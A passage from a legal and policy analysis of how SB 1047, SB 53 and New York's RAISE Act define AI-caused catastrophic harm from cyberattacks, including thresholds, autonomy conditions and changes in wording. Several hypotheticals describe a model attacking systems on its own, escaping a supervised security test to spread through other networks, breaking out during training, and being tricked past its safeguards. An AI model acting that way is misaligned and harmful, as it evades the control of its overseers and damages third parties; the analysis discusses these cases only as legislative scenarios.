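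Calvin's overview of the changes that Wiener announced on 15 August doesn't mention "precise instructions", though it covers matters as small as which contractors need their own whistleblower programme. Leaving the phrase out would be strange if it were new, so it seems at least as likely to have been added in July as in August. Calvin may also have considered it a clarification too minor to list.

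The supporters' summary, apparently from 19 August, mentions a model "providing precise instructions" for an attack but not a model "conducting" one. Perhaps legislators added "conducting" on 22 August, after noticing that this part of the definition covered a model that explained an attack but not one that carried it out. But the summary is imprecise, and it also leaves out mass casualties, which the committee had proposed adding in June.

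The June proposal referred to harms "caused or enabled" by a model. Calvin lists the change to "caused or materially enabled" among the August amendments and presents it as confirming that the bill didn't override ordinary tort law. He credits the amendments in general to talks with "industry, academic, and open-source stakeholders". Neither he nor anyone else seems to have named who asked for "materially" or "precise instructions".

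The letters from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, don't support crediting it with the bill's cyberattack wording. It is the obvious candidate because Crouse (2024) credited it with amendments to the bill in her headline, *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*.

The first, Anthropic's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), went to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee on 23 July. The company offered its support if the legislature made all the changes it proposed. Its main request was that a developer share liability after an actual catastrophe if its safety plan fell short of best practice in a way that "materially contributed" to the disaster. This would replace state judgment of safety plans before anything had gone wrong. "Materially contributed" is the closest the letter comes to the bill's "materially enabled", but it describes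 the plan's role in a disaster rather than the model's. Anthropic didn't ask for a change to the $500 million threshold or for the phrase "precise instructions".

It did ask for two changes it called minor to the definition of critical harm: deleting the "vague catch-all" and excluding military and intelligence operations in line with US national security objectives. The enrolled bill kept the catch-all and did not add the exclusion. The missing exclusion probably mattered little for cyberattacks. The bill defined critical infrastructure by effects in California, so a foreign power grid targeted in an American operation would rarely have qualified.

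Anthropic had more success on enforcement. The August amendments dropped the proposed Frontier Model Division, limited civil penalties to cases of harm or imminent danger, and made the quality of a developer's safety plan a factor in whether the developer had taken reasonable care. Anthropic had asked for all three changes, although Calvin attributed the division's removal only to "stakeholders" worried about institutional overhead.

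On 21 August Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Governor Newsom. In this second letter, also called *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), Anthropic judged the amended bill to be about halfway between its own proposal and the original. It thought the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but was "not certain of this". It still had concerns about audits, court orders, checks on cloud customers, short deadlines for reporting incidents, and whistleblower rules it considered open to abuse. It didn't repeat its complaint about the catch-all or object to the cyberattack provision. It also expected serious misuse of AI in areas like cyber and biology to become possible within as little as one to three years.

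### A blackout that costs $700 million

Suppose a criminal uses answers from a covered model to black out a large Californian electric utility, causing $700 million in damage but no deaths. The utility is critical infrastructure and the damage exceeds the $500 million threshold, but this is a critical harm only if the model gave him precise instructions for the attack.

In the mildest version, the criminal asks how power grids work and why past attacks on them succeeded, and the model gives the kind of answers found in a textbook. He plans the attack himself. The definition doesn't cover this blackout, although it causes the same $700 million in damage. The model's answers aren't precise instructions for an attack, an ordinary person could find the same material in a library, and it would be hard to argue that the answers materially enabled the blackout.

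Suppose the model gives him an attack program that someone else wrote and published. If the code came with directions for use, this looks much more like precise instructions. But the program is on a public website that any search engine would find, so the exclusion for public information very likely applies. It doesn't matter that most people couldn't understand the code, because the test is whether an ordinary person could get it. The answer changes if the program was available only on a criminal forum that admits members by invitation, or if the model rewrote it to work against this utility's equipment, since no public source has the rewritten part.

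In the most serious version, the criminal describes the utility's systems, and the model writes a step-by-step plan for attacking them, with advice on what to do if a step fails. These are precise instructions. Even if every fact in the plan is public, the plan itself isn't, and Calvin's virology example suggests that the exclusion doesn't apply. The plan must also have materially enabled the attack. For an amateur, it almost certainly did. An experienced group that already had a workable plan and only wanted a second opinion might have caused the same blackout without the model.

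The result would be the same if the model had carried out the attack itself while the criminal approved each command, because the cyberattack clause covers a model "conducting" an attack under any amount of supervision. The clause wouldn't apply if he had used a tailored plan against a retailer.

The bill would have adjusted the damage threshold for inflation each year. At 3% annual inflation, the threshold would have passed $700 million in 2037, and the same blackout would then have counted only if it caused mass casualties.

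Someone would also have to prove what the model told the criminal. The bill required developers to take reasonable care to ensure, as far as reasonably possible, that a model's actions and any resulting critical harms could be traced to it. A company that runs the model on its own servers can keep records of conversations. If the criminal had run a downloaded copy on his own computer, the developer would have no records, and investigators would depend on whatever he had left there.

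The bill required developers to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms, but it didn't make them liable whenever one happened. A company that had tested whether its model would produce this kind of attack plan and had installed good safeguards might have acted reasonably, even though one criminal got past them. In judging that, a court could compare the company's safety plan with those of other companies with similarly powerful models.

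### Whether ordinary coding help would create liability

Critics thought that developers would be held responsible for crimes they couldn't foresee. The California Chamber of Commerce, quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, complained that developers might be liable for "downstream uses over which they have no control". The problem is especially difficult in computer security because defenders ask for much the same help as attackers. A utility's own engineer may want a model to explain a flaw, write a program that proves the flaw is real, or plan a mock attack on the company's systems. Critics feared that if a criminal asked for the same things, the developer would be liable for providing ordinary help with code.

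One suggestion in online debate was to exempt anything a human expert could have supplied, at least for cyberattacks, since people can already write computer viruses. That exemption would have left very little of this part of the definition, because some human expert could plan almost any attack that is likely to happen soon. A model makes such help available to more people, since an expert costs far more than a model's answer and may refuse or call the police.

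The better reply relied on the bill's other limits. Explaining a bug isn't giving precise instructions for an attack on a power grid, and routine help with code doesn't create an unreasonable risk of a $500 million disaster. According to the supporters' summary, the public information exclusion meant the bill covered "only marginal risks", meaning dangers a model adds beyond those posed by information people can easily look up. The August amendments also replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", a standard courts already use in negligence cases. Calvin said the change was made because models can behave unexpectedly and nobody can foresee every harm.

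According to the Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024), developers would face no civil penalty without actual harm or an imminent risk to public safety. The blogger thezvi's *Guide to SB 1047* describes a narrower rule, with fines only where a failure of reasonable care caused or materially enabled a critical harm. The enrolled text is broader, allowing a penalty for a violation that caused bodily harm or "harm to property", with no minimum amount.

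The $500 million threshold defined the harm that developers had to guard against, but a much smaller loss could have led to a penalty. For example, a developer might have released a model that plainly could help someone black out a city, and taken no care to prevent it. If a criminal then used the model to do $40 million of damage to a water company, no critical harm would have occurred, but the developer would have breached its duty and the breach would have caused harm to property. If the computing power used to train the model cost $200 million, the maximum civil penalty would have been 10% of that, or $20 million, for a first violation and $60 million for a later one. The attorney general could also have sought damages.

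Courts could also act before any harm occurred. For example, the Future of Life Institute said a court could order a company to fix an egregious vulnerability, or to reduce an unreasonable risk before it continued selling its model. In its August letter, Anthropic accepted that the amendments had narrowed the state's powers to act before harm, but called court orders "still a vector for overreach".

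After the August amendments, the computer security publication SC Magazine quoted a critic who called the bill "a complete piece of theater".

The enrolled text does not seem to support the claim that everyday coding help would have made developers liable, but the bill could still have discouraged some legitimate security help. It had no exclusion for authorised security testing. An engineer's mock attack on her employer's network is presumably not a cyberattack, but a model often has no way to verify that the person asking is the engineer. A cautious company might have had its model refuse detailed requests about power stations and hospitals from everyone, including some people defending those systems. How much this would have hindered them is hard to guess, because nobody had to comply with the bill.

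### The veto

The enrolled bill reached Governor Newsom on 9 September, and he vetoed it on 29 September, a day before his deadline. According to Foley & Lardner (2024), he raised concerns about which models the bill covered.

That objection applies to the definition of a covered model, not the definition of critical harm. Coverage depended on computing power and a training cost of more than $100 million, so SB 1047 would have placed no duties on the developer of a cheaper model built specially for hacking, even though such a model could help a criminal cause the same $700 million blackout. Rewriting the cyberattack part of the critical harm definition wouldn't have fixed that.

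On this account, Newsom didn't object to the $500 million threshold, to counting attacks that a person carried out with a model's instructions, or to covering cyberattacks without requiring that the model act autonomously. His veto therefore doesn't explain why SB 53, which he signed a year later, left out hacking assistance and covered a cyberattack only if the model acted with no meaningful human oversight.

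## New York's RAISE Act as passed in June 2025: cyberattack as an autonomous crime

Five months after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Alex Bores, a Democrat in New York's Assembly, introduced a bill inspired by it, according to MultiState's *The RAISE Act*. Bores said he had narrowed and simplified the bill, Pluribus News' *N.Y. lawmakers make final push for AI regulations* reported. The simplified version omitted SB 1047's separate category for cyberattacks.

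Both houses passed the final text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), on 12 June 2025. It defines a critical harm as one that kills or seriously injures at least 100 people, or causes at least $1 billion in "damages to rights in money or property". A large developer's "use, storage, or release" of a frontier model must have caused or materially enabled the harm. A large developer is a company that has trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million on computing power to train such models.

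The harm must also fall under either a weapons provision, much like SB 1047's, or a crime provision. The crime provision covers an AI model that acts "with no meaningful human intervention" and does something that would be a crime under New York's penal law if a human did it. The crime must require intent, recklessness or gross negligence.

Neither limb mentions cyberattacks or critical infrastructure. The definition also has no catch-all for other grave harms, no exclusion for public information and no rule for adding up the harm from several attacks. A court could probably still add up the losses from forty robberies by one model, since "conduct" can describe a whole campaign, but SB 1047 addressed this explicitly.

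The phrase "rights in money or property" fits theft better than SB 1047's undefined "damage" did. A thief who empties a bank account breaks nothing, but the owner loses a right to money. The phrase less clearly covers lost sales, because a shop has no right to future sales.

### Which computer crimes fit

Suppose someone gives a model the name of an electric utility and leaves the model running. It breaks in and wipes the control software, causing a blackout that costs $1.3 billion. If a human had done this, several New York offences would fit.

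The basic offense is computer tampering in the fourth degree, which *N.Y. Penal Law Section 156.20*, as reproduced by Public.Law, defines as accessing a computer without authorization and intentionally altering or destroying someone else's data or program. The higher degrees add aggravating facts. For example, the New York State Senate's *Computer tampering in the third degree* covers tampering that is intended to further a felony or that causes more than $1,000 in damage. Every degree requires intent, so the utility attack would satisfy this part of the crime limb.

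The penal law also has an offence that resembles an attack on critical infrastructure. New York State Senate's *Criminal tampering in the first degree* applies to someone who intentionally causes a substantial interruption of a public service by damaging or tampering with the property of a gas, electric, water, sewer or telephone company, among others. Hospitals and banks aren't on the list. Their omission doesn't matter for the RAISE Act because any sufficiently blameworthy crime qualifies, so wiping a clothing retailer's servers counts as much as wiping a power company's.

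The crime provision also covers some conduct that a cyberattack clause might miss, such as a model impersonating a chief executive by phone and persuading staff to wire money. In New York this is larceny, which requires intent.

Some intrusions fit the RAISE Act's definition less neatly because of its mental-state requirement. The first offence listed in New York Courts' *CJI2d[NY] Penal Law Article 156* is unauthorized use of a computer, which only requires a person to act knowingly. "Knowingly" isn't among the RAISE Act's mental states, though a court might include it anyway, since acting knowingly is usually more blameworthy than acting recklessly. This problem wouldn't arise if a model broke in to steal, because computer trespass includes unauthorized access with intent to commit a felony. The Act's term "gross negligence" is also an awkward fit, since New York's penal law uses "criminal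 negligence". The Act's wording matches SB 1047's.

A harder problem is deciding what a model intended. The words "if committed by a human" mean a court need not decide whether software can be a criminal, but they don't establish the model's state of mind. A person may delete a hospital's records deliberately or carelessly, and the deletion looks the same either way. New York State Senate's *Computer tampering in the second degree* includes a version of the offence that covers altering or destroying medical records so that patients suffer serious physical injury. The person must have acted intentionally and consciously disregarded a known risk of that injury. Suppose a model corrupts several hospitals' records by mistake while tidying up their storage, and 120 patients suffer serious injuries. The casualty threshold is met, but the event might not be a critical harm unless another offence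 based on recklessness or negligence fits. To establish intent, investigators would have to look at the model's instructions, its logs and any reasoning it wrote down.

The autonomy condition is also hard to apply to the utility example, because a person chose the victim. "Intervention" usually means stepping into something already under way, so starting the model and leaving probably doesn't count, though a developer could argue that choosing the target was as meaningful as any other human decision. SB 1047's crime limb referred to human "oversight, intervention, or supervision", while New York's refers only to intervention. Read literally, New York's condition would still hold if a gang watched the whole attack on a screen, as long as nobody stepped in.

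### Whether "aiding and abetting" covers hacking assistance

The crime limb also covers "the solicitation or aiding and abetting of such a crime". This might seem to include hacking assistance, since a model that writes a criminal a step-by-step plan for a blackout is aiding him in an ordinary sense.

Whether a chatbot's help with a cyberattack meets the autonomy condition depends on which conduct has to be free of human intervention. If it is only the model's act of helping, the condition is easy to meet, because nobody steps in while a chatbot composes an answer. It would be met even if the criminal carried out every step of the attack himself. But on this reading nearly any help from a chatbot would satisfy the condition, and courts generally avoid readings that make part of a statute pointless.

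The narrower reading treats the criminal's requests and follow-up questions as meaningful human intervention in what the model does. The words about solicitation and aiding would still cover a model that acts without any person directing it. Such a model could solicit a crime by paying a stranger to plug a device into a bank's network, or aid one by helping another model break in.

The narrower reading seems better. A later statement by the sponsors, published by the New York State Senate, also supports it a little. They described the risks as "assisting in the creation of bioweapons" and "carrying out automated criminal activity", which suggests that they were thinking of AI helping people make weapons but committing crimes on its own. A press statement is weak evidence of what a legislature meant, though, and the text of the bill leaves the question open.

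Even on the broad reading, the mental state requirement would exclude a lot of assistance. New York holds a person responsible for someone else's crime if he intentionally aids it with the mental state the crime requires. A model doesn't meet that test if a criminal has fooled it with a story about a training exercise, or if it answers a general question about power grids.

Assistance could also matter because the crime limb refers to "an artificial intelligence model", which need not be the developer's own frontier model. For example, a gang could use a frontier model to build a small hacking program that is itself an AI model, then release the program to attack banks without supervision. The small model would commit the crime, and the developer's release of the frontier model may have materially enabled it.

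### Harm done by an intervening human

A further rule applies to the gang in that example. Under the June text, harm that an "intervening human actor" inflicts doesn't count as the result of a developer's activities unless three conditions hold. Tort law has a similar idea, in which a later person's act can break the causal link between someone's carelessness and an injury.

Criminals might download a frontier model that its developer has published, retrain it on records of past intrusions, and use it to steal $1.4 billion from a payments company. The analysis below assumes that they count as the people who inflicted the loss.

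1. The developer's activities must have been a "substantial factor" in bringing about the harm. Publishing the model probably was, unless the criminals could have done just as well with a different one.
2. The criminals' conduct must have been reasonably foreseeable as a "probable consequence" of those activities. This asks for more than a possibility. A developer whose own tests showed that the model was an excellent hacker, and that retraining easily removed its refusals, would find it hard to call the theft improbable.
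3. Alternative design, security measures or safety protocols must have been able to prevent or mitigate it reasonably. Keeping the model on the company's own servers would have helped, but it is arguable whether a decision not to publish a model is any of these.

If any of the conditions was not met, the loss was not a critical harm resulting from the developer's activities. The bill separately let a developer argue in an enforcement case that someone else was responsible.

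The rule is hard to apply to the crime limb. If the criminals did enough for a court to find that they inflicted the loss, it is hard to argue that the model acted with no meaningful human intervention. If they did very little, the model arguably inflicted the loss and the rule doesn't apply. The rule makes more sense for the weapons limb, where a person will usually make or release the weapon.

### Which wording changed before the vote

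The first Assembly version of the bill, reproduced on the New York State Senate's legislative site, already had the figures of 100 casualties and $1 billion in damage. Open States' *Relates to the training and use of artificial intelligence frontier models* (2025) dates its introduction to 5 March. New York doubled SB 1047's dollar figure and replaced its vague "mass casualties" with a number.

The autonomy condition in the Senate version of 3 June was still "limited human intervention". The stricter wording appeared in the version of 9 June, three days before the vote.

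| Part of the bill | Senate version of 27 March | 3 June | 9 June, as passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity threshold | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Autonomy condition | "Limited human intervention" | Unchanged | "No meaningful human intervention" |
| Developer's activities | Creation, use, storage or release | Unchanged | Use, storage or release |
| Harm by an intervening human | Counts if the developer made it substantially easier or more likely | Unchanged | Counts only if all three conditions hold |
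| Yearly independent audit | Required | Required | Not required |
| Maximum penalty for a first violation | 5% of the computing cost of the developer's frontier models | $10 million | $10 million |

The change from "limited" to "no meaningful" matters for attacks in which people do a small but important part. Suppose a model breaks into two hundred companies by itself, and a gang member then picks the thirty whose files the model should lock for ransom. The gang member's intervention is limited but hard to call meaningless. The March wording would probably have covered this attack, but the June wording probably doesn't.

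The earlier test for intervening humans also made it easier to link a developer to an attack. It resembled the "significantly more difficult" test in SB 1047's first version, since both compared the attacker's position with and without help. A model that cut the planning of a theft from six months to a week would easily have met the earlier test. Under the final test, the developer could still argue that the theft wasn't a probable consequence of releasing the model, or that no reasonable precaution would have stopped it.

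Dropping "creation" may have had an unintended effect. If a model breaks out during training and attacks a bank, its developer could argue that the harm came from creating the model rather than from using, storing or releasing it.

The bill's published history gives dates for these changes but no reasons. According to the notice for Capitol Pressroom's *Legislature wants safeguards on cutting-edge AI research* (2025), a radio interview from later that month, Bores discussed how amendments had curtailed the measure. Because the changes came late, some secondary accounts contain errors. Morgan Lewis' *New York Seeks to RAISE the Bar on AI Regulation* (2025), a law firm's summary from July, still gives the condition as "limited human intervention", while Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* has the wording that passed.

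### The arguments over scope and vagueness

In the Assembly debate, Jake Blumencranz, a Republican member, asked Bores about a model that brought down a plane with 87 passengers. He pointed out that this wouldn't be a critical harm, but a crash that killed 110 would. Bores answered that existing law dealt with liability after the event, and that the threshold was meant to identify the extreme cases developers should plan for. "We had to draw the line somewhere," he said. When Blumencranz suggested that the number was a little arbitrary, Bores agreed that choosing any number meant making a choice.

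This is a reasonable answer for a duty to plan. A model that can bring down a plane with 87 people aboard can bring down a larger one, so a developer couldn't ignore the danger because the plane carried fewer than 100 people. But the answer doesn't explain why the figure was 100 rather than 50 or 500.

Cyberattacks got little attention in that debate. Lester Chang, another member, said the only danger he could see was AI "scamming and stealing our secrets and money", and Bores responded by discussing AI's promise for cyber defence. When asked what the bill was meant to prevent, Bores named bioterrorism and models that resist being shut down. The sponsors did have hacking in mind, since their later statement quoted a warning about "AI-enabled hacking" from the International AI Safety Report, but they seem to have treated it as one kind of automated crime.

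After the vote, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote on X that the company had no official position on the bill, but that some of the bill's key definitions were too broad or unclear. His main example was "safety incident" rather than "critical harm". The bill required developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. He also worried that large fines for minor technical breaches could hurt smaller companies.

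Clark had a point about incidents, because the list included "unauthorized use of a frontier model", which could describe anyone who breaks a chatbot's terms of service. But such an incident counted only if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, so the autonomy condition also limited reporting. A thousand users getting a model's help with their own hacking would be weak evidence that the model was about to commit a crime causing $1 billion in damage on its own.

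The bill's other sponsor, Senator Andrew Gounardes, said he deliberately designed it not to chill innovation among startups or academic researchers, according to TechCrunch's *New York passes a bill to prevent AI-fueled disasters*. The $100 million spending test excludes nearly all of them. Nathan Calvin, who worked on both SB 1047 and this bill, told TechCrunch that it was meant to answer criticisms of earlier bills. It required no "kill switch", and it didn't hold companies accountable for critical harms merely because they had further trained someone else's frontier model.

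### The ban on deployment

The wording of the definition mattered as much in New York as it had in SB 1047, because the June text banned large developers from deploying any frontier model whose deployment would pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. "Deploy" included the company's own use of the model, except for training, testing and legal compliance. The attorney general could seek a court order and a penalty of up to $10 million for a first violation or $30 million for a later one.

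Under the ban's text, a company that sincerely judged its model safe could still have broken the law if a court found the risk unreasonable. MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* describes the ban as applying to a model that "the developer determines" would create such a risk, a limit that is not in the text.

Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* objected that the bill did not specify what an "unreasonable risk" was, and gave no examples or probability thresholds. That is true, and a developer estimating the chance of an attack that has never happened would have had little guidance. The foundation's claim that agency officials would settle the question is less convincing, because the June text gave no agency the power to write rules. Judges would have had to work out the meaning case by case, as they do with reasonableness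 in negligence law.

For cyber risk, whether the ban applied depended on what a model might do unattended. The better reading is that a developer could release a model that could only advise a human attacker, however good its advice. But few very capable hacking models would remain legal to release for long. Once a model can run an attack from start to finish, customers decide how closely to supervise it, and the developer would have to consider those who don't supervise it at all.

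Governor Kathy Hochul's rewrite removed the ban, according to a person familiar with the negotiations cited in Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). The chapter amendment then repealed and replaced the June text.

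## California's SB 53: cyberattacks with no meaningful human oversight

SB 53 began as a smaller bill dealing with whistleblowers and CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster. On 8 July 2025, less than a month after New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, Senator Wiener made it a successor to SB 1047 by requiring safety plans, public reports and incident reporting from the largest AI developers.

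The bill's July text covered any model able to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". The law Newsom signed on 29 September no longer covers assistance, and it covers a cyberattack only if the model acts "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".

### The governor's expert report

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts how California should regulate frontier models. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley led the group, which published its California Report on Frontier AI Policy on 17 June 2025. Senator Scott Wiener acknowledged in a press release, *What They Are Saying*, that the report endorsed no particular bill. Supporters and opponents of SB 53 both quoted the report.

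Opponents relied on the report's passage about "marginal risk", which advised policymakers to ask whether AI models create risks beyond those that society already accepts from older technology, such as search engines. That question makes a cyberattack provision harder to justify, because hacking tools and tutorials were available to criminals long before chatbots.

Supporters quoted the report's statement that there was "unclear but growing evidence" for some risks, including AI-enabled hacking. The report also quoted Google's documentation for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. Google thought revisions over the next few months might enable the model to "significantly assist with high impact cyber attacks" and cut their cost by a factor of ten or more. The legislature removed hacking assistance from the bill three months after the governor's experts cited this warning.

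### The July and September texts compared

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a 16 July hearing, summarises the 8 July text and prints the changes Wiener had agreed to make. The table's last column gives the enacted wording, which was in the bill by 5 September.

| Part of the definition | 8 July | Changes of 16 July | Enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
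| Deaths or serious injuries | More than 100 | More than 50 | More than 50 |
| Financial threshold | More than $1 billion in damage to "rights in money or property" | More than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property | Same as 16 July |
| Counting rule | A single incident, scheme or course of conduct | Unchanged | A single incident |
| Cyberattacks | The model can conduct one or assist in one | Unchanged | The model carries one out with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision |
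| Other crimes | Extortion, theft, and serious or violent felonies, with limited human intervention | Murder and assault named | Murder, assault, extortion and theft, under the same condition as cyberattacks |
| Weapons | Expert-level assistance | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Loss of control | The model can evade its developer's or user's control | Unchanged | The model evades its developer's or user's control |
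| Exclusions | None | None | Public information, lawful federal activity, some harm involving other software, lost equity value |

The July text defined a "dangerous capability" as a model's capacity to do one of four things, including conducting or assisting in a cyberattack. It defined a "catastrophic risk" as the risk of a large enough disaster involving one of those capabilities. An attack that a criminal ran entirely himself would still count if the developer's activities had materially contributed to the harm.

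In September the legislature merged the first definition into the second. The July text referred to what a model was able to do, while the merged definition refers to what it does in an incident. The legislature also moved cyberattacks into the same clause as murder, assault, extortion and theft, and tightened that clause's existing autonomy condition.

The merger also removed an early warning. The July changes would have required a developer to tell the attorney general the first time a model reached one of the company's own thresholds for a dangerous capability. If a company had set a threshold for helping people carry out cyberattacks, the state would have learned when a model crossed it, before anyone had been hurt. The enacted law still requires large developers to describe their capability thresholds in their frameworks, but crossing one is no longer a reportable incident.

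The committee's 11 September analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), lists the merger among several changes made "to address opposition concerns". It describes these changes as "narrowing and refining various definitions" and doesn't mention the removal of hacking assistance.

### The enacted cyberattack limb

The autonomy condition takes "oversight, intervention, or supervision" from SB 1047's crime limb and "no meaningful" from New York's June text. It is stricter than either, since SB 1047 allowed "limited" supervision and New York's text didn't mention supervision. A gang member who watches a whole attack without stepping in has probably supervised it, which would take the attack outside California's definition.

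SB 53 doesn't specify whose oversight counts. It most obviously means oversight by the person who set the model to work, but the developer's staff may also be monitoring the model for misuse. If that monitoring counted, a developer could argue that no attack by a model running on its own servers was autonomous. The better reading is probably that monitoring isn't meaningful oversight if it fails to detect an attack that causes a billion dollars in damage.

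The condition almost certainly applies to cyberattacks as well as to the listed crimes. The enacted text, which AGORA reproduces, refers to autonomous conduct "that is either a cyberattack or" one of those crimes. Goodwin reads the sentence this way, as does *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a summary posted on an online forum.

Neither the July nor the September text defines "cyberattack". The provision lists theft and extortion separately, so it covers an unsupervised model that empties bank accounts or demands a ransom, whatever "cyberattack" means. The word matters most for destruction and disruption, such as wiping a company's servers, because the list of crimes doesn't include vandalism or computer intrusion. It is less clear whether copying secrets without damaging anything, or disabling a hospital's network by mistake, counts as a cyberattack. The listed crimes have their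 own mental-state requirements, but the text states none for "cyberattack", although the word usually suggests a hostile purpose.

The definition doesn't mention critical infrastructure, and neither did the July text, so Wiener dropped SB 1047's target requirement when he wrote the new bill. A cyberattack by an unsupervised model that does $1.2 billion of damage now counts as a catastrophe whether it hits a clothing retailer or a power company. But if a criminal directs each step of the attack on the power company, this part of the definition doesn't cover it, even if the model gives him advice and writes code for him.

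A developer must still consider some risks from criminals. Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk must be foreseeable, and a company that sells a model able to run a long attack on its own can foresee that some customers will leave it unattended. The gap in the law's coverage is widest for models that are very useful to a skilled attacker but can't finish an attack without that person's help.

### More than 50 people, or more than $1 billion

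The July thresholds of 100 people and $1 billion almost match those in New York's RAISE Act, and the July phrase "damage to rights in money or property" is nearly identical to New York's. California's drafters very likely borrowed both from New York. The committee noted that the two bills defined risks similarly.

California then halved the casualty figure from 100 to 50, and nobody seems to have publicly explained why. The change appears in the marked-up text of 16 July, which the committee introduced as including "clarifying, technical, and cleanup amendments". The analysis discusses the other main changes at length, including audits, penalties and a new revenue threshold, but not this one. The statute requires "more than 50", so 51 serious injuries are enough. Halving the figure broadened the definition, unlike most later changes to it.

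SB 53 does not adjust its $1 billion threshold for inflation, so the threshold will slowly become easier to reach. After ten years of 3% inflation, it would be worth about $744 million in 2025 dollars. SB 1047 would have raised its $500 million threshold each year in line with inflation.

SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend annual updates, starting by 1 January 2027, to three definitions that determine which models and companies the law covers. The law does not require the department to review the definition of catastrophic risk, so legislators would have to initiate any change to that definition's dollar figure or autonomy condition.

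"Property" includes intangible property, which should cover data and cryptocurrency. Under section 22757.16, a drop in the value of a company's equity is neither property damage nor a property loss. The September committee analysis lists lost equity value among the exclusions, but the rule is in this separate section at the end of the chapter, not in the definition of catastrophic risk. The whistleblower chapter repeats the rule. If a cyberattack costs a company $300 million in repairs and its market value falls by $5 billion, only the $300 million counts.

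### The single-incident rule

The enacted text now requires all the deaths, injuries or damage to come from "a single incident". This change could matter a great deal because attackers often use one method on many victims. If an unsupervised model broke into 80 companies over six weeks and did $20 million of damage to each, or $1.6 billion in total, the July text would have counted the campaign as a "scheme, or course of conduct". The enacted text would count it only if all 80 break-ins formed one incident.

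A court could decide either way on whether a connected campaign counts as one incident. Courts must construe the law liberally to achieve its purposes, which favours counting it as one. But the legislature deleted the words that covered campaigns, and courts often treat such a deletion as deliberate. The case for a single incident is strongest when someone starts a program once and it spreads from company to company by itself, and much weaker when someone gives a model a new target each morning. Choosing the targets also makes the attacks look less autonomous.

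### Evading control

A cyberattack can also meet the definition under the clause on a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". That clause doesn't require the conduct to lack meaningful human oversight or to be a cyberattack or a crime, but the same severity threshold applies.

The part of the definition about evading control could matter when people are watching a model but can't stop it. Suppose a company asks a model to test the security of the company's network while engineers supervise. The model leaves that network, spreads through other firms' systems and causes $1.5 billion of damage while the engineers try to shut it down. The developer could argue that the model was under human supervision throughout, but that wouldn't help under this part of the definition, because the model evaded its user's control.

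The "evading" limb probably doesn't cover hacking assistance either. A model that helps a criminal is doing what its user wants, so it hasn't evaded the user's control. The criminal may have tricked the model into ignoring its developer's rules, but then the criminal got around the developer's controls, and "evading" suggests something the model does. Criminals routinely have to get past a model's safeguards, so if tricking a model counted as evasion, the requirement that a cyberattack have no meaningful human oversight would have little effect.

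### The exclusions

The first exclusion removes risks from information that a model outputs if the information is publicly accessible elsewhere "in a substantially similar form". SB 1047's version required that an ordinary person could reasonably get the information. SB 53 has no such requirement, so material in an obscure technical archive might count as public. But the exclusion may not cover a finished plan, which may have no public equivalent in a "substantially similar form". The exclusion matters much more for weapons than for cyberattacks, because the cyberattack provision no longer covers a model that merely gives someone information. When an autonomous model carries out an attack, the harm comes from the execution of its commands, although a developer might argue that the commands are also information.

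The second exclusion is for "lawful activity of the federal government". If a US agency lawfully used a frontier model to disable a foreign power grid, the risk wouldn't count as a catastrophic risk under the law. Anthropic had asked for a similar exclusion in SB 1047 without success. SB 53 has no equivalent exclusion for state or foreign governments.

The third exclusion covers harm that a frontier model causes in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. It adds little because the definition already requires the developer's activities involving the model to contribute materially to the harm.

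### What the companies and trade groups wanted

The California Chamber of Commerce and other technology trade groups opposed the July text unless the legislature amended it. In a letter quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, they objected that the ability to "assist in a cyberattack" was widely available from existing software. They wrote that people could already use the internet and ordinary computers to disrupt critical infrastructure with ransomware, and that the definition didn't focus on dangers unique to advanced AI. They also called it contradictory to refer to a single incident alongside a scheme or course of conduct.

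The groups then said a more focused safety plan would leave out, for example, blackmail, theft by deception, what appeared to be federal operations, publicly available data, nonmaterial contributions and cyber threats. By September the bill had adopted much of this. It excluded public information, lawful federal activity and software combinations to which the model made no material contribution, and it no longer contained the words "scheme, or course of conduct". It still covered extortion and theft by false pretense. On cyber threats the groups got roughly half of what they wanted, because the bill dropped hacking assistance but kept autonomous attacks.

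This is good evidence that the trade groups influenced the cyberattack wording, especially since the committee attributed the later changes to opposition concerns, but it doesn't prove that they proposed the final words. In their September letter, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted it, the groups no longer objected to the definition of catastrophic risk. They still opposed the bill unless it was amended, but they objected to its focus on large companies, its treatment of models that others had modified, and its provisions on confidentiality, whistleblowers and penalties.

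Chamber of Progress, which had also opposed SB 1047, called the July definition "vague and overreaching" and objected that evading human control was a highly abstract risk. Its letter is a less reliable guide to the bill because the group criticized a $100 million threshold for computing costs. The July text set its threshold in computing operations, and the $100 million figure the committee added was for annual revenue.

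According to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, argued publicly that a company following looser federal or international guidelines should not have to follow California's. The policy researcher Miles Brundage called it "very disingenuous" for OpenAI to present itself as keen on federal leadership when it had never set out coherent principles for federal regulation. The enacted law includes a much narrower version of Lehane's idea. It allows the Office of Emergency Services to let developers report incidents under a federal standard, but only if that standard is about as strict as California's or stricter.

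OpenAI may also have influenced the September amendments. A report by KQED (2025), a San Francisco public broadcaster, links to a Politico story about the amendments whose web address includes the words "with apparent input from OpenAI". This is weak evidence, and it doesn't connect the company to any particular change.

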